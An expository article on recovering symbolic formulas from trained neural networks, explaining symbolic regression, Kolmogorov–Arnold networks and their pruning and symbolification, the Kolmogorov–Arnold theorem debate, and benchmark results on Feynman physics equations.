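# Recovering readable formulas from trained neural networks: symbolic regression and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

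## What it means to recover a formula from a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs match a body of examples. Anyone can then run the function, but the weights give little idea of which function it is. Recovering a formula means replacing the network, or part of it, with a short expression in ordinary mathematical notation. Most of this work uses either symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit given inputs and outputs, or Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), whose parts are curves that a person can plot and perhaps recognise.

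Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, introduced that kind of network and gave a small example of what it can do. They generated data from

$$f(x,y)=\exp\left(\sin(\pi x)+y^2\right)$$

and trained a network with 15 learned curves on them. After they had pruned away the superfluous curves and matched the rest to named functions, three were left. One curve turns $x$ into $\sin(\pi x)$ and another turns $y$ into $y^2$; the network adds the two results and passes the sum through an exponential. The software then printed $1.0e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$, which is the formula behind the data, with π shown to two decimals.

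This case is about as favourable as one could design, because the researchers knew the formula and it consists of one-variable functions and a sum, which is all that a KAN contains.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a formula with unknown constants, such as $y=ax+b$, and estimates $a$ and $b$. Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. Programs usually store each candidate formula as an expression tree. In the tree for $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$, the plus sign is the root, the sine and the square are on the branches below it, and the variables and constants are the leaves.

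The classic search method is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of random formula trees and scores each one on its error and size. It drops most of the poor scorers and breeds new trees from the rest, either by swapping branches between two trees or by changing a single node. It repeats this for many generations, but it is not guaranteed to find the best formula. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Infinitely many formulas also pass through any finite set of points.

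A longer formula can nearly always fit better, so the search returns several candidates instead of one. The Pareto front is the set of formulas for which no other candidate is both shorter and more accurate. For example, suppose the data come from $\sin x$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. The formula $x$ is as short as possible and has an error of up to 0.16, while the cubic $x-x^3/6$ has an error of less than 0.01. If the user has allowed sines in the search, the cubic is not on the front, because $\sin x$ is both shorter and more accurate. Otherwise the cubic stays on the front, and someone unfamiliar with the sine function might well mistake it for the underlying law.

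### Fixed functions and learned functions

The ordinary neural network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j\Big).$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Strictly speaking, such a network is already a formula. It is just a hopeless one to read. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, write out a line through the origin that bends twice, at $b_1$ and $b_2$, with slopes $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$:

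$$a_1x+(a_2-a_1)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b_1)+(a_3-a_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b_2).$$

A ReLU network that has learned a sine wave approximates it with many straight segments joined at bends, and the formula sin(x) doesn't appear anywhere in the network.

In a KAN the connections carry the learned functions and the nodes only add. A layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$ computes

$$y_j=\sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i),$$

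where each edge function $\phi_{ji}$ is a curve in one variable. Before anyone gives it a name, the curve is usually a spline, a smooth curve that joins polynomial pieces at grid points. Liu and colleagues write the spline as $\sum_i c_iB_i(x)$, where each $B_i$ is a fixed bump that covers only a few grid intervals and training adjusts the heights $c_i$. To this they add a scaled copy of a fixed smooth function, $x/(1+e^{-x})$. With cubic pieces on $G$ intervals a spline has $G+3$ heights, so a KAN needs many more numbers than an MLP of the same shape. The hope is that a much smaller shape will do.

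The three-curve network above is a [2,1,1] KAN, meaning it has two inputs, one hidden node and one output. A [2,2,1] KAN can even represent multiplication exactly. One hidden node computes $x+y$ and the other computes $x^2+y^2$, and the output is $\frac{1}{2}(x+y)^2 - \frac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2) = xy$. A reader of this network would see three parabolas and three straight lines, and would have to do some algebra to find the product.

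### The theorem behind the name

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem came out of pure mathematics. David Hilbert had conjectured, in the thirteenth of his famous problems, that some continuous functions of three variables are not combinations of functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted this, and in 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved something stronger: functions of one variable and addition are enough. For any continuous $f$ on the closed cube $[0,1]^n$,

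$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\phi_{qp}(x_p)\Big),$$

with continuous one-variable functions throughout. The equality is exact, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasises, whereas the corresponding theorem for MLPs promises only an approximation. In network terms the right-hand side is a KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. With two variables that makes ten inner functions and five outer ones, the same 15 curves with which Liu and colleagues started.

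They summarize the theorem by saying that addition is, in a sense, the only true multivariate function. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, objects that the original theorem covers only continuous functions and so excludes division, though the claim holds under a later theorem that extends the representation to discontinuous functions.

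In Ismailov's statement, the inner functions $\phi_{qp}$ are universal, meaning that the same ones work for every $f$. Someone reading them would therefore learn nothing about a particular $f$, and everything specific to it must be in the outer functions.

*The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) shows this in a simplified version that doesn't require continuity. For $x=0.27$ and $y=0.95$, spreading out the digits of $x$ gives 0.2070, and spreading and shifting those of $y$ gives 0.0905. Their sum, 0.2975, contains the digits of both numbers, so a single outer function can assign it the value $f(0.27, 0.95)$. This works for any function of two variables, because the outer function can recover $x$ and $y$ from the sum and apply $f$. But the outer function is badly behaved. Schmidt-Hieber proves that in the binary version it is discontinuous even when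 $f$ only returns its inputs.

Kolmogorov's own construction keeps every function continuous, but this makes the inner functions rough. They resemble the "devil's staircase", a curve that climbs by ever smaller steps, and their graphs are fractal, so no list of named functions will contain them.

### Irrelevant or relevant?

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed Kolmogorov's theorem as a foundation for multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. Poggio and Girosi (1989) gave two reasons in a memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*. First, a network must be smooth to generalise and withstand noise, but the theorem's inner functions are far from smooth. Smooth replacements do not always exist, because Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954 that some functions of several variables are not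 combinations of differentiable one-variable functions. Second, a network that is useful for learning has fixed units with adjustable parameters, but in the theorem the form of the outer function changes with $f$, and describing it takes at least as much information as describing $f$.

Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered that both difficulties disappear if an approximation is enough. The rough functions are limits of smooth ones, so one can stop partway, at a staircase whose steps are ordinary sigmoids (the S-shaped functions that MLPs of the time used). The inner staircases cut the cube into small boxes with gaps between them, and the outer function gives each box roughly the right value. Points in the gaps get wrong values, which is why the construction uses $2n+1$ shifted copies of the boxes. Since a point has only $n$ coordinates, it can fall into the gaps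 of at most $n$ copies, so it always lies in a box in the majority of them.

Kurkova's argument seems right about what networks can represent, and the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Poggio and Girosi had explicitly left room for approximations. But the argument does little for readability, because the networks it describes are too large to read as formulas. Kurkova estimates that the two hidden layers need $nm(m+1)$ and $m^2(m+1)^n$ units, where $m$ grows with the desired accuracy. For two variables and $m=10$, that is 220 and 12,100 units.

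Liu and colleagues accept that the one-variable functions in the theorem may be impossible to learn in practice, and they give up the theorem's guarantee. Their KANs can have any width and any depth, and the edge functions have to be smooth. They know of no version of the theorem that covers these deeper networks. In its place they offer a bet about the world, namely that the functions people meet in science are mostly smooth and built up from simple parts. One of their examples, for four variables $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, is

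$$e^{\sin(a^2+b^2)+\sin(c^2+d^2)},$$

which a three-layer KAN can represent with smooth curves and a two-layer one perhaps cannot. On a close variant of this function they found that a [4,9,1] network, the shape that the theorem prescribes for four variables, did much worse than a narrower network with one more layer.

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" proves that if a function has a smooth KAN representation, the error of a KAN with cubic splines shrinks as $G^{-4}$ as the number of grid intervals $G$ grows. This rate is the same for any number of inputs, although the constant may depend on that number. The toy functions meet the smoothness condition because the researchers built them that way, but nobody knows beforehand whether a new dataset will.

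### Three routes to a formula

Symbolic distillation leaves an ordinary trained network as it is and runs symbolic regression on its inputs and outputs, or on those of one of its parts. The search is easier because the network gives an output for any chosen input, without measurement noise, and because a part often has fewer variables than the whole. AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, uses networks in a related way. It trains one on the data and tests whether the learned function splits into pieces with fewer variables, which are easier to search for separately.

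The second way to recover a formula is to read it from a trained KAN. Liu and colleagues prefer this to plain symbolic regression, which they call brittle because a failed search leaves the user with nothing to inspect. If the data follow a Bessel function (a standard function in physics with no elementary formula) and the search doesn't include Bessel functions, symbolic regression fails, while a KAN still fits a good curve. The example supports their case on accuracy, but as formula recovery it is a partial success at best, since someone still has to recognise the curve.

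The remaining approach is to train a network whose nodes already compute operations such as products, sines or logarithms. Training has to switch most of these nodes off so that the connections left form a formula. The researcher therefore has to choose the operations before seeing any results.

Schoots and colleagues prove that a trained MLP can always be converted exactly into a KAN, and they suggest that this would make it more interpretable to users. This looks optimistic, because every edge function in the converted network is a straight line or a rescaled copy of the same ReLU, so the reader still has to interpret the same weights, only arranged differently. They also warn that one-variable functions can be too complicated to interpret.

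### Describing the network and describing the world

Whichever route produced it, a formula $S$ invites two questions that people often run together. Does it describe the network $N$ it came from? And does it describe the law $f$ that generated the data? Fidelity is the answer to the former, the closeness of $S$ to $N$. The two are related, because at every input

$$|S-f|\le|S-N|+|N-f|,$$

so a faithful formula for an accurate network is itself accurate. Without the accurate network this argument fails. If $N$ learned something false from sparse or biased data, a perfectly faithful $S$ repeats the mistake. It can go the other way too: replacing a slightly wobbly spline with a clean sine lowers fidelity and may bring the formula closer to the law. A physicist would be pleased with that. Someone who needs to predict what the network will do, wobbles included, has lost something.

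In the opening example, Liu and colleagues kept training the constants after they had identified the curves as named functions, and they took an error at machine precision as proof that the formula was correct. Because that error compares the formula with the data, it is good evidence about the law behind the data, but it does not measure how closely the formula matches the spline network it replaced.

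A formula's match to the world can be graded at four levels, which the earlier sine data can illustrate. The lowest is fitting held-out data, meaning points from the same range that the researcher kept back from training. Between −1 and 1, the cubic $x-x^3/6$ and the slightly mistuned $0.98\sin(1.02x)$ both do this to within 0.01. Only the mistuned sine reaches the next level, the right function family. Neither is an exact recovery, which requires an expression algebraically equivalent to the true law. The formula $\cos(x-\pi/2)$ would qualify, although it looks different from $\sin x$.

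The fourth grade requires the formula to hold outside the training range. At $x=3$ the true value is 0.14; the mistuned sine gives 0.08 and the cubic gives −1.5. An exact recovery should pass this test, but only as far as its constants are accurate. If the printed $\sin(3.14x)$ is used in place of $\sin(\pi x)$, the error is too small to notice between −1 and 1 but reaches a quarter of a cycle by $x=1000$. With real measurements, the law itself may also change outside the observed range, and only new data can show whether it does.

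## How a Kolmogorov–Arnold network is turned into a formula: one worked example

Liu and colleagues work through the toy function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ with a hypothetical user called Alice, who has the data but not the formula. She does not know that three curves are enough, so she starts with a larger network than necessary, a [2,5,1] KAN. Every node connects to every node in the next layer, which makes $2\times5+5\times1=15$ curves, one on each edge. Each of the five hidden nodes adds a curve in $x$ to a curve in $y$ and sends the sum through a third curve to the output. Most of Alice's work is removing twelve of the fifteen curves.

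### The grid under a curve

A spline covers a limited range, which grid points divide into intervals. Liu and colleagues start every grid with a range of −1 to 1, so with five intervals the points are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The inputs stay inside that range, but the sums at the hidden nodes may not. For example, $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$ runs from −1 to 2. The software therefore stretches each grid during training to cover the values its spline receives. If those values run from −3 to 3, the points move to −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3.

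The user can also refine a grid without training from scratch, because least squares gives the heights on the finer grid that best reproduce the old curve. Liu and colleagues did this on the toy function with 1,000 training points, going from 3 grid points to 1,000. The training error of the [2,5,1] network dropped at nearly every refinement, but its test error fell and then rose again. They expected the rise to begin at about 67 intervals, where the 15 splines have as many parameters as there are data points, and observed it at about 50. A [2,1,1] network, which has the right shape from the start, reached a lower test error, so the extra curves in the larger network made it less accurate as well as harder to read.

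### Two penalties

If training minimises only the prediction error, a network that spreads the work over fifteen curves can do as well as one that uses three. Liu and colleagues therefore add two penalties. The first is the L1 penalty, which measures the size of an edge function by its mean absolute output over the $N$ data points,

$$|\phi|_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left|\phi(x^{(s)})\right|,$$

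and adds up these sizes over a layer $\Phi$ to give $|\Phi|_1$. The second is the entropy of the shares that the edges have in their layer's total:

$$S(\Phi)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|_1}{|\Phi|_1}.$$

The quantity that training minimises is then

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\Big(\mu_1\sum_l|\Phi_l|_1+\mu_2\sum_l S(\Phi_l)\Big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are usually both 1.

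For example, take the five edges that lead from the hidden nodes to the output. If all five are the same size, each has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is $\ln 5\approx1.61$. If one edge has a share of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the entropy is

$$-0.96\ln0.96-4\times0.01\ln0.01\approx0.04+0.18=0.22.$$

So the entropy is low when a few edges do most of the work, whatever the total size of the layer.

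An L1 penalty on the weights is a standard way to thin out an MLP, but its KAN counterpart was not enough on its own for the toy function. Without the entropy penalty, Liu and colleagues found many duplicate curves in the trained networks. This can happen because duplicating a curve need not change the L1 penalty. A single hidden node can compute $g=\sin(\pi x)+y^2$ and send it through an exponential. Five hidden nodes can instead each compute $h=g/5$ and send it through the curve $\frac{1}{5}e^{5h}$, and their outputs also add up to $e^g$. The second network has five times as many curves, each a fifth of the size, so its L1 penalty is the same. Its entropy is much higher. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the two layers together have an entropy of about 3.86, against 0.64 for the network with a single hidden node.

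The 0.64 isn't zero because the correct network needs two curves in its first layer. The entropy penalty therefore penalizes the true structure too, though less heavily, and too large a $\lambda$ can remove part of it. Liu and colleagues report that the outcome on the toy function also depends on the seed, and that an unlucky seed can leave the pruned network larger than necessary. If the grid has too few intervals, a single curve cannot bend enough, and training tends to use several curves in its place.

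### Removing nodes and naming curves

In Alice's case, four of the five hidden nodes look useless after this training. Each node gets an incoming score, which is the size of the largest edge function leading into it, and an outgoing score, which is the size of the largest one leading out. Pruning keeps a node only if both scores are above a threshold, by default 0.01. Both are needed because a node with no output has no effect on the result, and a node with no inputs can contribute only a constant. One hidden node survives, which leaves a [2,1,1] network. With five intervals per grid, this step reduces the adjustable values from 150 to 30.

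The rule removes whole nodes, so a surviving node keeps its weak edges. The software's reference page, *kan package*, lists separate commands for removing single edges and nodes by hand.

Alice can now look at three plots. If she recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential, she assigns these functions herself. Otherwise the software can list candidates from the function library for each curve, or automatically assign the top candidate to every edge.

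The learned curves are usually shifted and stretched versions of the named functions. For instance, the inner edges might carry $0.5\sin(\pi x)+0.3$ and $0.5y^2-0.1$, and the outer edge $e^{2h-0.4}$, where $h$ is the sum at the hidden node. The network's output would still be exactly right. For each candidate function $f$, the software therefore fits

$$y\approx c\,f(ax+b)+d,$$

where $x$ and $y$ now stand for the input and output of that one edge. It searches for $a$ and $b$ by trying a grid of values, repeatedly. For any particular $a$ and $b$, $f(ax+b)$ is just a column of numbers, so linear regression gives $c$ and $d$ directly as the slope and intercept of a straight line. The quality of the fit is $R^2$, the fraction of the curve's variance that the named function accounts for.

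The tutorial *Example 4* shows an automatic run that selected a sine ($R^2$ = 0.99999), a square ($R^2$ = 0.9999997) and an exponential ($R^2$ = 0.999999).

A high $R^2$ does not single out one function. Between −1 and 1, $200-200\cos(0.1y)$ differs from $y^2$ by less than 0.001, and its $R^2$ against a true square is above 0.9999999, so it matches the square more closely than the tutorial's spline does. Tiny errors in the spline could therefore determine whether the square or the cosine fits it better, which is one way the function chosen for an edge can change from one run to the next. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) makes the choice of symbols part of training.

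### The last constants

Once every curve has a name, Alice has twelve constants left, four for each edge. Several of them are redundant. Whatever their values, the network now computes a function of the form

$$C\exp\left(A\sin(\omega x+\varphi)+B(y+\delta)^2\right)+D,$$

which has seven. The constants so far come from fits to the splines, so they reproduce the splines' errors. Alice therefore trains them again on the original data, and they should move towards $A=B=C=1$, $\omega=\pi$ and zero for the rest. A computer algebra program then writes out the expression at the output node and collects the constants. With the made-up values above, the exponent becomes

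$$2\left(0.5\sin(\pi x)+0.3+0.5y^2-0.1\right)-0.4=\sin(\pi x)+y^2,$$

and the shifts disappear.

In the tutorial, twenty steps of retraining reduced the loss to $2.1\times10^{-10}$ on the training data and $2.8\times10^{-11}$ on the test data. *Example 4* describes this as almost machine precision, meaning that the remaining error is mostly the computer's rounding, and concludes that the formula is very likely exact.

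For data without noise, it seems sound to take an error that falls to machine precision as a sign that the formula is right. A spline network can keep lowering its error as the grid gets finer, so a small error there is little evidence of the law's form. The formula has only seven constants to adjust. If one of its functions is wrong, even the best constants normally leave an error that further training cannot remove, whereas with the right functions the error keeps falling until it reaches the rounding limit. The slow cosine is an exception. It gets closer to the square as its frequency falls and its factor grows, until rounding stops the improvement, so a loss that levels off a little above machine precision is worth checking. The test doesn't work with noisy measurements, because even the true formula leaves an error about as large as the noise.

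The core of the procedure is still in use. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teaches it with the same penalties and scores. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026) looks for formulas for the energy stored in rubber-like materials. It also prunes a KAN, replaces its curves with symbols and then refits the coefficients of all the edges.

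### Products and quotients

The toy function suits a KAN because it needs no multiplication. But a [2,2,1] KAN can multiply by using the identity $2xy=(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on $f(x,y)=xy$, and after pruning it to [2,2,1] they found that it had learned just the curves that the identity requires.

*Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) repeated the exercise. Pruning reduced the parameters from 255 to 102 and cut both training and test error by more than a factor of ten. Replacing the curves with named functions left nine parameters and a test error of about $10^{-17}$. The paper concludes that the method can distinguish true multiplicative structure from spurious correlations. That seems overstated, because the network itself contains no multiplication. The product appears only when a person or the algebra program expands the squares.

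For division of positive numbers, a [2,5,1] KAN shrank to [2,1,1], with logarithms on the inner edges and an exponential on the outer one:

$$\frac{x}{y}=\exp(\log x-\log y).$$

This is the same shape as the network for the toy function, so the diagram alone doesn't show which operation a network performs. Longer formulas need more layers. For the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, automatic pruning reduced a [4,3,3,1] network to [4,2,1,1]. The first layer takes the differences, the second squares and adds them, and the third takes the square root.

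The logarithm trick also works for products of positive numbers, but zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *KAN 2.0*, give a way round this, which is to add a constant $c$ large enough to make both numbers positive:

$$xy=\exp\left(\log(x+c)+\log(y+c)\right)-c(x+y)-c^2.$$

It is correct, but nobody would want to find it in a network and work out what it means.

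### Multiplication nodes and better scores

*KAN 2.0*, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, adds nodes that multiply their inputs, usually two at a time, alongside the nodes that add. Trained on $xy$, such a network used one multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines. An ordinary KAN trained for comparison used $\frac{1}{4}\left((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right)$ instead, which Liu, Ma and colleagues say took them some thought to recognise. The KAN in the earlier paper had the same shape but used a different identity for the same product. The multiplication nodes have no adjustable parameters, so the two penalties apply as before.

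Multiplication can also make a formula harder to read. The toy function equals $e^{\sin(\pi x)}\times e^{y^2}$, so a network with a multiplication node could represent it with just two nonlinear curves. But neither is a shifted and stretched copy of a single named function. Liu, Ma and colleagues had a similar problem with the kinetic energy of a relativistic particle, which in suitable units is $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}-1$ at speed $v$. The search over simple functions could not identify this curve, because it is a power applied to a quadratic. They had to assume the quadratic and fit a second small KAN to find the power.

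*KAN 2.0* also replaces the sizes used in pruning. The L1 size is a local measure, and a large curve is irrelevant if the rest of the network ignores its output. The new attribution score starts at the output, which has a score of 1, and works backwards. For an edge from node $i$ to node $j$,

$$B_{ij}=A_j\,\frac{E_{ij}}{N_j},\qquad A_i=\sum_j B_{ij},$$

where $A$ is the score of a node, $E_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the edge's output over the data and $N_j$ is that of the whole node. Suppose a node with a score of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 5, and one of the edges leading into it has a standard deviation of 3. That edge then scores 0.3. If the node has no influence on the output, its score is 0 and so are the scores of all edges leading into it, however large they are.

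On the toy function, the new scores gave a cleaner diagram than the L1 sizes, because many active curves in the first layer led to inactive ones in the second. The second test was

$$y=(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2,$$

where all four variables matter equally. The attribution scores showed this, while the L1 sizes made $x_3$ and $x_4$ look more important than the other two. Such a mistake is possible because a network can halve the curves leading into a node and make up for it in the next layer. The L1 size changes when that happens. The attribution score does not, since it depends on a ratio.

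The scores also apply to inputs. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the target is $\sum_i x_i^2/2^i$, so each variable matters half as much as the one before. A user who sees that only the first five have high scores can drop the rest.

### Looking for structure before looking for symbols

A further addition tests how the variables combine before anyone tries to identify the function each curve represents. If a function is a sum of a part that depends only on $x$ and a part that depends only on $y$, its mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y$ is zero. If it is a product of two such parts, the mixed second derivative of $\log|f|$ is zero. The toy function passes the second test, since its logarithm is $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$. A more general test checks whether a group of variables affects the result only through one combined quantity, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$.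 The software applies these tests repeatedly and draws the result as a tree.

For $qvB/m$, Liu, Ma and colleagues first train a large KAN and test how its variables combine, finding that the four separate into factors. They then train a second KAN built with that structure and identify each of its one-variable curves as a known function. The splitting step resembles AI Feynman's and doesn't depend on KANs. In simple cases, the same tests also recovered the correct tree structure for the variables from MLPs.

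The tests need a well-trained network. For $\sin(x_1)/\sqrt{x_2^2+x_3^2}$, both kinds of network at first seemed to separate into three factors, and the correct structure, in which $x_2$ and $x_3$ belong together, appeared only later in training. Liu, Ma and colleagues also warn that the results can depend on the seed and on the threshold for treating a derivative as zero. Training fits the function's values, not its second derivatives, and a tiny ripple that barely changes the values can greatly change those derivatives.

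### Fit, simplicity and the user's judgement

The software in *KAN 2.0* ranks the functions it suggests for a curve by simplicity as well as fit. This is sensible because a square can then rank above a slow cosine that fits equally well. The top suggestion therefore also depends on how heavily the software weights simplicity and which functions it counts as simple.

In the relativistic example, Liu, Ma and colleagues used physics rather than simplicity to choose between two functions. In the second small KAN, the correct power $x^{-1/2}$ was among the top five candidates, but $x^{1/2}$ fitted the spline slightly better. They chose $x^{-1/2}$ because the kinetic energy has to grow without limit as the speed approaches that of light, and only $x^{-1/2}$ allows this. An automatic run that always takes the best fit would have picked the wrong function, and retraining could not have corrected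 it because it changes only the constants.

Well before this point, the user has to choose the inputs, the starting shape, the number of multiplication nodes, the strength of the penalties and the library. The user then decides whether to accept a formula or try another seed. The new software saves a version of the network after each change, so the user can go back and test a different guess. In an example with the relativistic mass $m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, the trained network used both $\beta=v/c$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, which the researchers had supplied as extra inputs. After retraining, the test error was $6.5\times10^{-4}$ without $\gamma$ and $2.0\times10^{-6}$ without $\beta$, so they kept $\gamma$. Supplying $\gamma$ had already given the network most of the formula, because the relativistic mass equals $m_0\gamma$.

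Prior knowledge can also do harm. Liu, Ma and colleagues generated data from a known law for the stress in a rubber-like material, which depends on the nine entries $F_{ij}$ of a matrix that describes the deformation. For one component of the stress the true formula is

$$P_{12}=0.42\sum_{k=1}^{3}F_{1k}F_{2k}.$$

When they started the network from the standard law for small deformations, $0.42(F_{12}+F_{21})$, training produced that law plus a few small corrections, with a loss of $7\times10^{-3}$. A network with a random start found the correct formula, with a loss of $6\times10^{-9}$. For another component, they got the correct formula only after adding the determinant of the matrix as an input, which they assumed was important. They say that their prior knowledge skewed the process, and they present the example to show how easily a user can test guesses.

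### The case against searching directly

Alice has several reasons to train a KAN rather than give her data directly to a symbolic regression program. Such programs are brittle, as mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues add that a KAN improves gradually by gradient descent and shows its curves along the way, so the user can see where a problem is and fix it. Alice also doesn't have to choose a library before she begins, because she can restrict it after seeing that most of the trained curves are straight lines or parabolas.

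Matching a function to each edge's curve separately makes the search much smaller. With three edges and a library of twenty functions, a program has to do 60 fits, whereas there are 8,000 ways to choose the three functions together. The drawback is that the function that best fits a slightly wrong curve may not belong to the best formula.

The criticism that symbolic regression is brittle is less fair, because a user whose search misses the exact law can still look at the approximate formulas on the Pareto front. Alice's success is also hypothetical, so it gives little evidence of how often either method works in practice. Liu and colleagues concede that symbolic regression would be a reasonable choice for the toy function itself.

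## Textbook physics equations: right answers in unexpected forms

Liu and colleagues wrote the toy function themselves, in a form that suits a KAN. The formulas in physics textbooks are a better test, since nobody chose them with KANs in mind. One of them is the rule for adding velocities in special relativity. If a train moves at speed $u$ and a passenger walks forward inside it at speed $v$, both as fractions of the speed of light, then someone on the ground sees the passenger move at

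$$f(u,v)=\frac{u+v}{1+uv}.$$

At everyday speeds $uv$ is tiny, so the two speeds add. At $u=0.5$ and $v=0.6$ the result is $1.1/1.3\approx0.846$, so the passenger stays below the speed of light.

Liu and colleagues first worked out by hand a KAN that could compute $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. It used two layers to multiply $u$ by $v$, one to invert $1+uv$ and two more to multiply the result by $u+v$, which made five layers with the shape [2,2,2,2,2,1]. Logarithms would have made the multiplications shorter, but $u$ and $v$ can be negative. When the researchers trained KANs on examples of the formula and pruned them, the best one had only two layers, with the shape [2,2,1].

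Two layers are enough because of an identity for the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

$$\tanh(a+b)=\frac{\tanh a+\tanh b}{1+\tanh a\,\tanh b}.$$

Let $a=\operatorname{artanh}u$ and $b=\operatorname{artanh}v$, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The right-hand side is then the velocity formula, so

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v).$$

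Physicists call $\operatorname{artanh}u$ the rapidity. Velocities combine in a complicated way, but rapidities add, and the nodes of a KAN perform addition. The speeds above have rapidities of 0.549 and 0.693, which sum to 1.242, and $\tanh 1.242\approx0.846$, as before. Liu and colleagues print "arctan", the ordinary inverse tangent, where the identity needs artanh. This must be a slip, because with arctan the same speeds give 0.763.

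### Who found the rapidity?

Neither training nor pruning identified any curve as a known function. Liu and colleagues saw that the pruned network was shallow and explained this "in hindsight" by the rapidity trick, which they already knew. They suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity might discover it from a KAN. That is possible, but the identity needs only a [2,1,1] KAN, and the pruned network has one more hidden node than that, so it may have been computing the formula, or approximating it, in some other way.

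Their software tutorial *Example 10* also produces the formula. It starts from a [2,1,1] network, the shape that matches the identity, and keeps the speeds between −0.9 and 0.9 to avoid the points where artanh becomes infinite. In an earlier version of *Example 10*, the authors noticed that the two inner curves looked the same and locked them together. The software then ranked named functions for one of these curves, with artanh first ($R^2$ of 0.999992) and the tangent second (0.999825). For the outer curve, it ranked tanh first. The user assigned these functions and retrained the constants, which reduced the test loss to $2.1\times10^{-6}$. After rounding the constants to four decimals, the software printed the rapidity formula.

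The software suggested the right functions, but people who knew the answer chose the network's shape and accepted the suggestions. They had also set the preference for simple functions to zero. The software assigns the tangent a lower complexity than artanh, so a strong enough preference would have ranked the tangent above artanh.

### The Feynman equations

Velocity addition is one of 27 equations in a larger experiment. They come from a collection of formulas in Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, in a version without units, and Liu and colleagues used those with at least two variables. (With one variable, a KAN is just a spline.) For each equation they trained four kinds of network:

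- a KAN with a shape that they had worked out by hand from the formula;
- KANs with five nodes per hidden layer and two to six layers;
- pruned versions of those KANs;
- MLPs with the same widths and depths and three choices of fixed function.

They tried three seeds for every setting and reported the best result.

The pruned shapes were usually smaller than the hand-built ones. For $1/(1+ab)$, for example, the hand-built shape was [2,2,1,1] and pruning reached [2,1,1]. If $a$ and $b$ are positive, there is an exact formula of that smaller shape:

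$$\frac{1}{1+ab}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\log a+\log b}}.$$

A reader would see two logarithms and a falling S-shaped curve, but nothing that looks like a product. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such compact forms can make a network harder to interpret.

Liu and colleagues found that KANs and MLPs were comparably accurate on average. In their table, the best pruned KAN had a lower error than the best MLP on 15 of the 27 equations. On velocity addition, the MLP had the lowest error of the four networks compared, $6.2\times10^{-4}$ against $1.2\times10^{-3}$ for the pruned KAN. They suspect that the Feynman equations are too smooth and simple for KANs to show an advantage.

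None of these errors shows that a network had recovered a formula exactly. They measure how well splines fit the data, and for the pruned KANs they lie between about $5\times10^{-6}$ and $9\times10^{-3}$, whereas an exact formula would reach the rounding limit. The smallest shapes in the table only had to get the error below 0.01. A [2,2,1] KAN managed this for the bell curve

$$\frac{e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}},$$

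although the obvious exact version needs a third layer, and the most accurate pruned network had one.

A network with the right shape can still fit a formula poorly. For the law of refraction, $\arcsin(n\sin\theta)$, the hand-built [2,2,2,1,1] network ended with an error of 0.12, while the best pruned network, which had the same shape, had an error of 0.0008. The hand-built network could have represented the formula, but its training did not find the right curves.

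### Is it the network or the spline?

Liu and colleagues had more success with 15 special functions of two variables, such as Bessel functions and elliptic integrals. The best KAN had a lower error than the best MLP on all 15. But a KAN has many more parameters and needs much more arithmetic than an MLP of the same shape, so the result depends on whether the networks are matched by shape, parameter count or amount of arithmetic.

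*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compares KANs and MLPs at equal numbers of parameters and at equal amounts of computation. The choice of measure matters because, by the paper's formulas, a KAN connection with cubic splines on five intervals has 11 parameters and needs about 262 arithmetic operations, while an MLP connection has one weight and needs two operations.

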